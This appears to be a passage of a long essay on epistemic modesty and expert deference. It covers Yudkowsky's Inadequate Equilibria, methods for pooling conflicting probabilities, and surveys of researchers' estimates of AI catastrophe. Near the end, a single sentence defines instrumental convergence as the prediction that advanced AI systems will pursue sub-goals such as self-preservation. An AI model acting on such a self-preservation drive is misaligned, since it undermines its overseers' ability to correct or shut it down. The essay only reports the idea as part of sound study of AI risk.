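Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent a couple of months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, which are money or effort they can no longer recover. His colleague Anna Salamon thought they should find some volunteers and improvise a lesson instead. She still disagreed after hearing his reasons, but he trusted his own judgment, and the script failed badly. He concluded that she was about as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became much slower to disagree with her.

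He argues that modesty couldn't have helped, since there was no majority or academic mainstream to follow, and outsiders would have said he had the better record. A reader replied that he had confused modesty with siding with the majority, and that since neither of them was an expert teacher, a modest person would have asked one. Another reader asked who the experts on teaching rationality were supposed to be, given that psychologists who study biases say they know little about curing them.

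Both readers have a point. An experienced teacher would probably have known whether to test a lesson early, even without knowing about sunk costs. But choosing a teacher as the expert requires a view about what the problem is. The same difficulty arises with AI catastrophe, where people may reasonably disagree about whether to consult machine-learning researchers, forecasters or historians of technology.

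### Institutions where nobody gains by being right

Yudkowsky's positive argument comes from economics. He begins with a case where he thinks it is correct to defer to the market, the price of a large company's shares relative to similar shares over the next few months. Investment firms pay physicists and mathematicians a great deal to estimate these prices, and pay the better ones more. The results come in quickly. Anyone who spots a mistake can make a lot of money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. If Yudkowsky thought he saw an obvious mistake in such a price, he would conclude that he was wrong.

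He contrasts this with the Bank of Japan. In a draft paper, he had said that Japan's monetary policy was badly wrong because the bank was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, since the subject was outside his expertise and Japan's slump had other possible causes, such as an ageing population. Yudkowsky thinks a modest person would go further and doubt that an outsider could spot a mistake that the bank's own economists had missed. He answers that the bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. An outsider who saw the mistake couldn't make money by betting against Japanese shares either, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. Even a profitable bet wouldn't have changed the policy. A mistake could therefore last for years while many people knew about it.

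The incentives only remove the presumption that the bank must have been right. They don't show that it was wrong, and Yudkowsky says that competent policy wouldn't have surprised him either. To conclude that the bank was wrong, he relied on economists who criticised it, especially the blogger Scott Sumner. He thought he could follow their arguments, and he had seen some of them make good predictions.

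He thinks choosing between experts who already disagree is much easier than discovering something new. He estimates that most people will have at most two chances in their lives to improve substantially on what their civilisation knows, and that each will take years of work. About once a year, they might combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them personally. They can choose between disagreeing experts much more often.

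Yudkowsky's attempt to treat his wife's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter, is an example of the personal kind. A small lamp designed to treat it hadn't helped, but a winter trip to Chile had. He put up 130 LED bulbs in their home rather than assume that doctors would already have recommended this if it worked. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent more time under fewer lights. This was one patient without a comparison group, and he said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But the bulbs cost only about $600, so he could think them worth trying without being confident that he knew better than doctors.

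### What happened in Japan

Less than a month after Yudkowsky's exchange with his friend, the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that real economic growth then rose to 2.3% after an earlier downward trend, and he took this as confirmation.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* that Kuroda's policy didn't produce benefits as clear as Yudkowsky had claimed, and that this error undermines a key point of the book. Other readers thought the prediction hadn't really been tested, because the Bank of Japan never achieved the sustained inflation that Yudkowsky's argument called for. Sumner defended the policy, pointing to a rise in share prices and very low unemployment. He added that slower growth in the working-age population would have held back economic growth anyway. He thought the criticism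 showed only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

The earlier damage is also open to dispute. One critic noted that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States. Another questioned the argument about incentives, because central bankers gain prestige from a strong economy and politicians press them to deliver one.

Yudkowsky may have been right about Japan, but many experts shared his view. He later found that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank and that earlier governments had hinted that it should create more money. A modest person who weighed the opinions of economists in general, not just those on the bank's board, might have agreed with him. Yudkowsky accepts that a defender of modesty would say this, but thinks it misses his point that an important institution can keep making a costly mistake even after respected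 experts have explained it. The example is therefore better evidence against trusting official decisions than against deferring to experts.

Yudkowsky also applies the argument to his own field. Before 2015, he says, almost no academics worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. If academics had little to gain from the work, their absence was only weak evidence that there was nothing useful to do.

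Estimates of AI catastrophe lack nearly everything that makes share prices reliable. Forecasters don't quickly learn whether they were right, and they can't collect on a bet that humanity will die out. This is a reason to trust the average expert estimate less than a market price, but not to trust a dissenter more, because dissenters get no feedback either.

### Lewis's two claims

In an exchange with readers of his 2017 essay, Gregory Lewis said that Yudkowsky's position holds only if experts fail fairly often in ways that let a careful outsider do better, and if outsiders can reliably tell when this has happened.

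An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose the experts are wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and an outsider suspects them of error 80% of the time when they are wrong and 20% of the time when they are right. The outsider will then suspect them 26 times, correctly in 8 cases and wrongly in 18, so only 31% of the outsider's dissents will be right. If the experts are wrong on 30 of the 100 questions, that figure rises to 63%. So even a person who is good at detecting expert failure will usually be wrong to dissent if such failures are rare.

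Yudkowsky himself warns that people who conclude that every institution they examine is broken have learned nothing about any of them. He and Lewis disagree about how common institutional failures are and how well people can detect them.

Lewis's reply that biased experts may still be more reliable than their critics also applies to experts with bad incentives. A drug company may care only about evidence that helps it sell a drug, but such evidence is easier to get if the drug works.

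He also thinks the record of Yudkowsky's community counts against it. He says specialists in the philosophy of religion, animal consciousness, quantum mechanics and free will are usually unimpressed by its answers, even when they agree with the conclusions. He reports that academic decision theorists who had seen the community's work in their field were lukewarm at best. He credits it with one big success, on AI, and little else. The examples in the book didn't persuade him, because Yudkowsky had taken the argument about Japan from a recognised authority and the medical example involved one person.

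One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that good ideas can take decades to spread between fields, so specialists may be slow to recognise them. Another reader said that Lewis's description didn't match their own conversations with physicists. All of this rests on personal impressions, and the specialists' reactions would look much the same whether Yudkowsky's community was ahead of them or wrong. The community did take AI risk seriously before most experts did, but that doesn't show that its estimates of the risk were accurate.

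Carl Shulman, a researcher who had discussed these questions with Lewis, took a position between them. He thought Yudkowsky had had some striking successes but assumed too often that a field was broken. Shulman recommended finding out why the experts disagree with you, and whether they claim to know something you don't. He thought Yudkowsky had done this for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens. Physicists who reject it publish their reasons, so an outsider can compare the arguments. Shulman hadn't seen similar care in Yudkowsky's claims about nutrition.

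This makes the decision to trust yourself depend on work you can do. It also makes deference harder to distinguish from ordinary argument, because you may have to study the dispute in some detail before you can tell which experts deserve more weight.

### Hero licences

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) calls *Inadequate Equilibria*, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". The clearest example is a supplement to the book, *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which imagines a conversation in 2010 between Yudkowsky and a critic called Pat Modesto. Yudkowsky has just started writing a Harry Potter story about a boy who reasons scientifically. A masked stranger from 2014 asks how likely the story is to do extremely well, which includes becoming the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on a large website. Yudkowsky says 10%, and Pat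 says 0.1%.

Pat reasons that only 1% of the stories, about 5,000, are serious competition. Yudkowsky might reach the top tenth of those, which gives him a 1 in 500 chance. Pat lowers this to 1 in 1,000 because other websites have better stories. Pat also points out that Yudkowsky has never written a Harry Potter story and hasn't asked the leading authors for advice, and is indignant when the stranger reveals that Yudkowsky hasn't read all the original books.

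Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". In his view, Pat is asking him to prove that he already has the status to match his ambition, when the real question is whether he can write the book. He has read the best competing stories and thinks he knows what they lack, so knowing how many other authors there are adds little to his estimate of how hard they are to beat. He also complains that people can use the "outside view" to dismiss any ambitious project, because they can always choose a reference class in which most attempts failed.

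Pat replies that nobody who buys a lottery ticket, not even the eventual winner, can give a good reason to expect to win. The character Yudkowsky answers that we know the odds of a lottery, whereas Pat's figure came from a rough method that might be wrong. If the story succeeds, Pat should start to doubt the method.

That is correct only if the observer chose the case before knowing how it would turn out. Success is 100 times as likely on a 10% estimate as on a 0.1% estimate, so such an observer who began 99% sure that Pat's 0.1% was the right one of the two should end up about 50% sure. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when the story was already a success. If 1,000 writers had made similar plans and Pat was right about all of them, about one would still have succeeded, and only that writer would have had a reason to write the dialogue. The 10% also isn't a recorded forecast,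 since the stranger says Yudkowsky wouldn't have put it in those terms in 2010.

The dialogue also describes a more direct check, in which Yudkowsky estimated ten unknown quantities, giving a range for each that he was 90% sure contained the true value. One true value fell outside its range. A well-calibrated person should expect this result, but ten questions are very few, and someone whose ranges contained the truth only 70% of the time would do at least as well in about 15% of such tests.

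### Do superforecasters support either side?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people estimated the chances of near-future events. Some participants, whom he called superforecasters, did better than the others year after year. Readers of Yudkowsky's book disagreed about what this means for modesty.

Some thought the success of superforecasters counted against modesty, because it shows that some people reason much better than average and can know that they do. Others replied that no serious version of modesty treats everyone as equally reliable. Superforecasters learn that they are unusually good from their scores, which anyone can check, and careful combinations of many people's forecasts still beat almost every individual.

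Moving the average of ordinary forecasts further from 50% tends to make it more accurate, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. According to one reader, the same adjustment makes superforecasters' averages less accurate. A defender of modesty thought this was because superforecasters had already learned from one another and adjusted their own numbers. The reader thought superforecasters might simply have ignored weaker forecasters. The result fits both explanations, so it doesn't favour either side.

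Another participant identified a more useful disagreement, over how to weight people who have no track record. Both sides would give more weight to people with good records. When there are no records, Yudkowsky's supporters would give more weight to people who use better methods, such as revising their estimates often, while proponents of modesty doubt that this would beat equal weighting. Researchers could test this with tournament data by weighting forecasters by their methods alone and checking whether the result is more accurate than a simple average. The answer would matter for forecasts of AI catastrophe because nobody has a record there.

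Tetlock recommends balancing the inside and outside views, which is less one-sided than Yudkowsky's advice. *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that Yudkowsky expects the outside view to fail in new situations, whereas Tetlock reports that superforecasters look for comparisons even when an event seems unique. The reviewer trusts Tetlock more on this subject and wasn't convinced that modesty is generally harmful, but thought Yudkowsky's book helped to identify areas where it is.

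### How to test the dispute

Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw its advocates outperform other people. A fair comparison would need a list of disagreements recorded before anyone knew the answers. Stories of famous mavericks can't replace such a list, because people remember the mavericks who were right.

For each disagreement, the dissenter would write down their own credence, the experts' credence and the reason for thinking the experts were wrong. If Yudkowsky is right, people who choose their disagreements carefully should beat the experts on questions where nobody gains by being right, but should not beat the market on share prices. Lewis would expect most dissents to fail, even when the dissenter had a plausible explanation of how bad incentives had misled the experts.

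Doing better than chance wouldn't be enough to justify a dissenter in trusting their own reasoning over the experts. Suppose someone records 100 claims that they consider 70% likely and the experts consider 20% likely, and 30 turn out to be true. The dissenter has found claims that the experts underrated, which takes some skill. But on one standard score, the average squared gap between the credence and the truth, the dissenter gets 0.37 and the experts get 0.22, where lower is better. Someone who had treated the dissent as a reason to move from 20% to 30% would have got 0.21 and beaten both. Lewis would expect this pattern from a talented contrarian. If 70 of the claims had come true, the dissenter would have scored much better than the experts.

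One reader suggested estimating how often institutions fail by comparing past decisions with the verdicts of later historians, who have different incentives. The reader's impression from military history was that early writers often blame leaders for apparent mistakes that historians excuse after more thorough research, though some turn out to be real mistakes.

Lewis describes a quicker test for a single argument. A contrarian and a sceptic pay an expert to read the contrarian's case. If the expert changes their mind substantially, the sceptic covers the fee, and otherwise the contrarian does. This works only if both sides trust the expert to judge fairly, and Yudkowsky might not trust an expert in a field he considers broken. The test also measures whether an argument persuades experts, not whether its conclusion is true. There are no outcomes against which to score predictions of AI catastrophe,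 so a dissenter's track record would have to come from nearer-term questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do in a year. Someone could predict those very well and still be wrong about whether humanity will survive.

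## How to combine conflicting probabilities into one

Someone who gives other people's estimates some weight still has to combine several probabilities into one. The examples so far have mostly used a simple average, as *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) does, but there are other pooling rules. The choice of rule hardly matters when one person says 80% and another says 40%, because a simple average gives 60% and the main alternative gives 62%. For AI catastrophe, some people's estimates are more than a hundred times larger than others', so the choice can make the combined estimate several times larger or smaller.

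### Three pooling rules

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle probability when they are put in order. With an even number of people, it is halfway between the middle two.
- The geometric mean of odds works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Turn each probability into odds with o = p / (1 − p), multiply all the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability with p = o / (1 + o).

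In a study of disagreement about AI catastrophe, the typical answer was 20% in a worried group and 0.12% in a sceptical group. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is about 10%. As odds, they are 0.25 and 0.0012. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%. The table shows how the results change when an invented third person at 3% is added, and then when the sceptic's estimate is made a hundred times lower.

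| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0.12% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20%, 3%, 0.12% | 7.7% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 20%, 3%, 0.0012% | 7.7% | 3% | 0.45% |

The change in the last row barely affects the arithmetic mean and doesn't affect the median, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three quarters. A good rule should respond to this change if the sceptic has strong evidence, but not if the sceptic just likes small numbers.

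Converting probabilities to odds before taking their geometric mean ensures that the combined probabilities add up to 100%. A comment on *aggregating forecasts* illustrates this with forecasts of an 80% and a 99% chance of rain. The geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a 95.2% chance of rain, which leaves 4.8% for no rain. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead gives 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to less than 100%.

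### When each rule makes sense

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the estimates is right and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who knows nothing about a subject and asks two experts, who say 10% and 1%. If each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust, the answer is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%.

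The philosopher Toby Ord has defended the arithmetic mean by imagining a choice between a sure prize worth 10 and a gamble that might pay 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of paying and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean makes the gamble worth about 25, so you should take it, while the geometric mean of odds makes it worth only about 5. If the second expert instead says the chance is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and the gamble is worthless however large the prize and whatever the first expert knows. Ord thinks this is clearly wrong.

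The case for the geometric mean of odds is strongest when everyone is judging the same question and each estimate contains some of the truth. This method also has a useful mathematical property called external Bayesianity, which means that if everyone agrees on the strength of new evidence, it doesn't matter whether you pool their estimates before or after they update on it. Suppose both groups consider some new evidence four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The worried group moves from 20% to 50%, and the sceptical group from 0.12% to about 0.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 6.5% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 31% if you pool first and 25% if you pool afterwards.

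The mismatch, which looks like a serious defect in the arithmetic mean, arises only if you don't adjust your trust in the forecasters for how well they anticipated the evidence. The worried group thought the new evidence more likely than the sceptics did, so seeing it is a reason to trust the worried group more. If you start with equal trust and update it by the usual rules of probability, the worried group's weight rises from 50% to 61%. The weighted arithmetic mean is then 31%, whichever order you use.

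Taking the median requires fewer assumptions than taking either mean. It is sensible if a few of the answers might be careless or insincere, but it ignores whatever the people with the most extreme answers know.

In tests on questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds usually does a little better than the arithmetic mean or the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that it beat both on forecasts by 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. On 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule, reducing the arithmetic mean's gap from 0.138 to 0.122.

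These results are of limited use for combining estimates of AI catastrophe as far apart as 20% and 0.12%. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved as yes, and when all the estimates lie between 10% and 90%, the two means usually differ by no more than three percentage points. The right way to combine 20% with 0.12% depends on why the groups disagree. If they have different views of how AI will develop, and one view is roughly right, the combined estimate should be close to 10%. If they share a view but each group has noticed different evidence, it could be much lower. The first explanation seems more accurate to the extent that people who are optimistic about one part of the problem also tend to be optimistic about the others.

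### When agreement should make everyone more confident

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which is sometimes a mistake. Suppose two peers both start at 50% on some claim, and each then finds separate evidence that moves them to 70%. In odds, each has gone from 1 to 7/3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone with both pieces should multiply twice, which gives odds of 49/9, or about 84%. Every averaging rule would leave the two at 70%, because it in effect counts only one of the two pieces of evidence.

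Ord gives a more extreme example. Three people, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this if they had the king, so C must have it and is certain to win, even though neither estimate was above 50%.

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, conclude that people should combine their evidence and not just their credences. In their example, Ahmed has seen a coin land heads on 30 of 100 tosses and Beatrice has seen heads on 3 of 10, so both think the next toss has a 30% chance of landing heads. If they watched different tosses, their combined evidence is 33 heads in 110, which is still 30%. Their agreement makes that estimate more certain but doesn't justify a more extreme one, because both samples are evidence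 of how often the coin lands heads.

The amount of evidence behind each probability matters a good deal. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10, so both estimate the chance of heads at 30%. If ten more tosses all land heads, Ahmed's estimate rises to 40 out of 110, or 36%, while Beatrice's rises to 13 out of 20, or 65%. Someone who knows only that their pooled credence was 30% can't tell how far to update on the new tosses. And if Beatrice's ten tosses were among the hundred that Ahmed saw, her estimate adds no information, and it would be a mistake to count those tosses twice.

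Babic and colleagues say their method gives the same result as multiplying people's odds, as in the 84% case, when the evidence is independent and everyone starts from a uniform prior, which treats the possibilities as equally likely. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI risk. Two researchers who both say 70% after reading the same arguments are more like two people who watched the same tosses.

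### Extremising

Forecasters rarely know exactly what evidence they share, so some use a rough correction called extremising. They pool the estimates, raise the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1, and convert the result back into a probability. This moves the answer further from 50%. With d = 2, a pooled estimate of 70% becomes 84%, as in the case of the two peers.

Extremising helps when forecasters have different pieces of the evidence, or when they are underconfident and give numbers too close to 50%. It makes the combined estimate worse when they have shared what they know, as the superforecasters may have done, because it counts the same evidence twice.

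In the study by Satopää and colleagues, extremising the geometric mean of odds gave the most accurate results, but the researchers picked the best value of d after they knew the outcomes. On Metaculus, a d of 2.5 made the forecasts worse on a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, while a d of 1.55, also chosen with hindsight, made them better. Metaculus forecasters were quite underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a value that suited the old questions could easily be wrong for new ones. In a fairer test, the value for each question was based on the previous 100 questions. Over roughly 200 questions, extremising did about as well as not extremising.

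Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) showed that if each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before, the value of d with the best worst-case performance for a large group is about 1.73, the square root of 3. Their method also moves the estimate away from the forecasters' prior, which need not be 50%.

This last detail could matter a great deal for AI risk. Suppose that two people with independent evidence both put the risk at 3%. If they both started at 50%, their evidence sharply lowered their estimates, and together they should be at about 0.1%. If they both started at 1%, their evidence raised their estimates, and together they should be at nearly 9%. The same two estimates can therefore justify answers that differ by a factor of about ninety. Anyone who extremises a low average in the usual way is assuming a starting point of 50%, and it's far from clear that people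 who give low estimates of AI risk began there.

### Double counting and social influence

Lewis explains why pooling works. If each person's guess is the truth plus a random error, the errors partly cancel, and the average of 100 guesses has a typical error one-tenth that of a single guess. As with Condorcet's jury, this holds only if the errors are independent. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of 100 guesses is only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, and adding more people barely helps.

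Deference creates correlation of this kind. In Lewis's example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, while Beatrice and Charlie are each 40% sure. Their average is 53%, but it rises to 60% if Beatrice has already moved halfway to Adam's estimate. If Charlie also defers before he reports, the average moves still closer to Adam's estimate, even though both Beatrice and Charlie found his view unconvincing.

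A person can make the same mistake alone. After averaging his probability with Beatrice's, Adam might still want to give some weight to the shape of the leaves, which he thinks she underrated. But their shape is why he said 80%, so the average already reflects it.

One reader of Lewis's essay simulated what happens when a whole crowd defers. People guess the weight of a cow one after another, and each of them uses the same rule:

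guess = D × (average of the guesses so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

Here D is the weight that each person gives to the crowd. The higher D is, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer. Individuals did best when everyone set D at about 78%, but this made the crowd less accurate. The formula implies that, after 100 guesses at that level, the crowd's average has a typical error about 40% as large as one person's, compared with 10% if nobody had deferred. That is about as accurate as the average of six people who guess without deferring.

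The simulation also showed a conflict between individual and group accuracy. As long as the others give the crowd less than about 78% of the weight, any one person will make a better guess by copying the average completely. If everybody does that, no new observations enter the average and it stops improving. These are unpublished results from one simple model, which leaves out the arguments that people who discuss AI risk also exchange. Still, the mechanism isn't specific to guesses about cows. Opinion pollsters have a similar problem, known as herding, when they adjust their results towards those of other polls and so make the average of all polls less accurate.

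The conflict largely disappears if people act on their all-things-considered view and publish their independent impression, as Lewis recommends. A reader preferred that people state both. This seems better where practical, since someone who hears only an impression of 50% may wrongly assume the speaker would bet at those odds. In either case, people need to label which kind of probability they are giving. A survey that asks only for "your probability" of an AI catastrophe will collect a mixture of the two, and no pooling rule can separate them afterwards.

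### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, using answers from people who mostly thought it was much higher. This low estimate is mostly due to the choice of pooling rule. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that had put the risk at roughly ten times his figure.

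The data came from 42 people Bates recruited through Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. They gave a probability for each step in a path to catastrophe adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The steps included whether alignment will turn out to be hard and whether a misaligned system could disempower nearly all of humanity. When Bates multiplied together a single figure for each step, the risk came to 18.7%.

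Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all runs was 1.6%.

Bates explains the low result by pointing out that high and low answers don't cancel when you multiply. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave that unchanged. This effect lowers the result of a typical run, but not the arithmetic mean. If there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as if you ignored the uncertainty and used 50% for both steps.

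The main objection in the comments was to the random mixing. A commenter imagined Aida, who gives 10% for each of six steps, and Bjorn, who gives 99% for each. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%. If you think each is equally likely to be right, the answer is about 47%. If you instead pick one of their answers at random for each step, the arithmetic mean is under 3%, because 62 of the 64 possible combinations include answers from both. But Aida and Bjorn probably disagree at every step for the same underlying reason, so most of the combinations would describe futures that nobody expects.

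Bates called this the strongest argument against the method. The survey answers were correlated, though Bates thought not strongly enough to change the conclusion, and a second calculation kept each respondent's answers together:

| How the answers were multiplied | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

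The two rows aren't perfectly comparable because some respondents skipped questions, but they show that the low figure comes mainly from the averaging rule. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the estimate by six or more, whereas mixing the answers reduces it by less than half under either rule.

Another commenter questioned that switch. If the runs stand for worlds we might be living in, the fair odds for a bet on catastrophe come from the arithmetic mean, which is 9.6% even after the mixing. Bates replied that there were reasonable arguments for both averages and that the spread of the results mattered more than any single figure. The spread does show that a few very high answers account for much of the average. But anyone who wants one probability from this survey, and thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, should use 17.3%, which is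 close to the figure Bates started with.

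## Which experts to count on AI catastrophe

People who want to defer to experts on AI catastrophe first have to decide who the experts are. Gregory Lewis faced the same problem in deciding whom to defer to on the existence of God. With AI, even computer scientists can disagree almost completely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

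Nobody has expertise in AI catastrophes as such, because there haven't been any. Machine-learning researchers know how today's systems work. Safety researchers know the arguments about how future systems could go wrong, and staff at AI labs have seen systems that outsiders haven't. Investors may know less than any of these groups, but they lose money when they are wrong.

### Machine-learning researchers

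Researchers who publish on machine learning are well placed to judge technical progress, but they have no special knowledge of how governments or companies would respond to a dangerous system and no unusual skill at forecasting. People also tend to enter a field because they expect it to succeed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, raises the concern that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Researchers' funding and reputations probably also benefit when the public sees AI as both powerful and safe.

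According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led four large surveys of these researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), went to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of those with working addresses, 15% responded (2,778 people). Three questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to existential catastrophe as defined earlier. Each respondent saw at most one of these three. A more general question asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

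| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% | 9.0% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Naming a specific cause may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

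The mean in the last row is much lower, even though respondents to that question had to assume that very advanced AI will exist, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely. They also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and thinking about the good ones may have reduced what they gave to the worst. The mean for much the same group of people ranges from 9% to 19%, depending on the wording.

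The choice between median and mean matters even more. On the first question, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Anyone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

Grace's team ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

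The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when slightly more people choose the higher figure. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In the new survey, 51% did across the three versions of the question.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the 25th percentile of the new answers was 1% and the 75th was 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so there is no consensus for an outsider to adopt. Lewis advises being uncertain in such a case, but the outsider still has to pick a number. If three people with estimates of 1%, 10% and 25% represented the whole group, the arithmetic mean of their estimates would be 12%, while the geometric mean of their odds would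 give about 7%.

The low response rates could also distort the results if worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this in 2023 by describing the survey vaguely in the invitations and offering participants $50. They looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to matter much. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. The true share giving catastrophe at least a 10% chance would then be about 20%, not 40%. The same assumption would reduce the 51% in the newer survey to about 26%, which is still a substantial share of the field.

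Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with Grace's results, since a researcher could put the risk at 10% and still worry more about disinformation. But it suggests that many researchers who give a substantial number when asked for one don't spend much time thinking about the risk.

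### Safety researchers and who joins them

Safety researchers have usually spent longer on the arguments for catastrophe than anyone else. They also have the most obvious selection problem, because few people devote a career to preventing something they consider impossible. Their funding depends on other people taking the risk seriously.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people invited to a 2026 summit on existential security. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. A commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

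The median safety leader's estimate of the risk is only two and a half times the median machine-learning researcher's. Estimates vary much more among machine-learning researchers, whose 75th percentile is 25 times their 25th. Choosing between the two professions therefore affects the answer less than choosing which individuals to trust within either one.

Selection can make agreement among specialists misleading. Suppose 1,000 researchers study the arguments for catastrophe and 100 find them convincing. Half of those 100 go on to work on safety, along with 1% of the other 900. The field then has 50 members who accept the arguments and nine who don't. An outsider who surveyed the field would find that 85% of its members accept arguments that 90% of the researchers who studied them had rejected. The specialists might still be right, but their agreement would be poor evidence of it.

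Selection of this sort can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question as Grace's respondents. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap is probably due to who chose to attend.

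### Does knowledge produce concern?

Field tried to find out why experts disagree by measuring what they knew. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten people were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. He asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk.

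Most respondents knew little about the safety ideas. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry.

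The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety ideas. Field concludes that better communication should start with the basic concepts, which makes sense if learning the arguments makes people worry. But people who already worry have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation. Familiarity with some of the terms also reflects membership of a community as much as knowledge. Few people would come across "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should aim at, unless they read the writers who worry most about AI.

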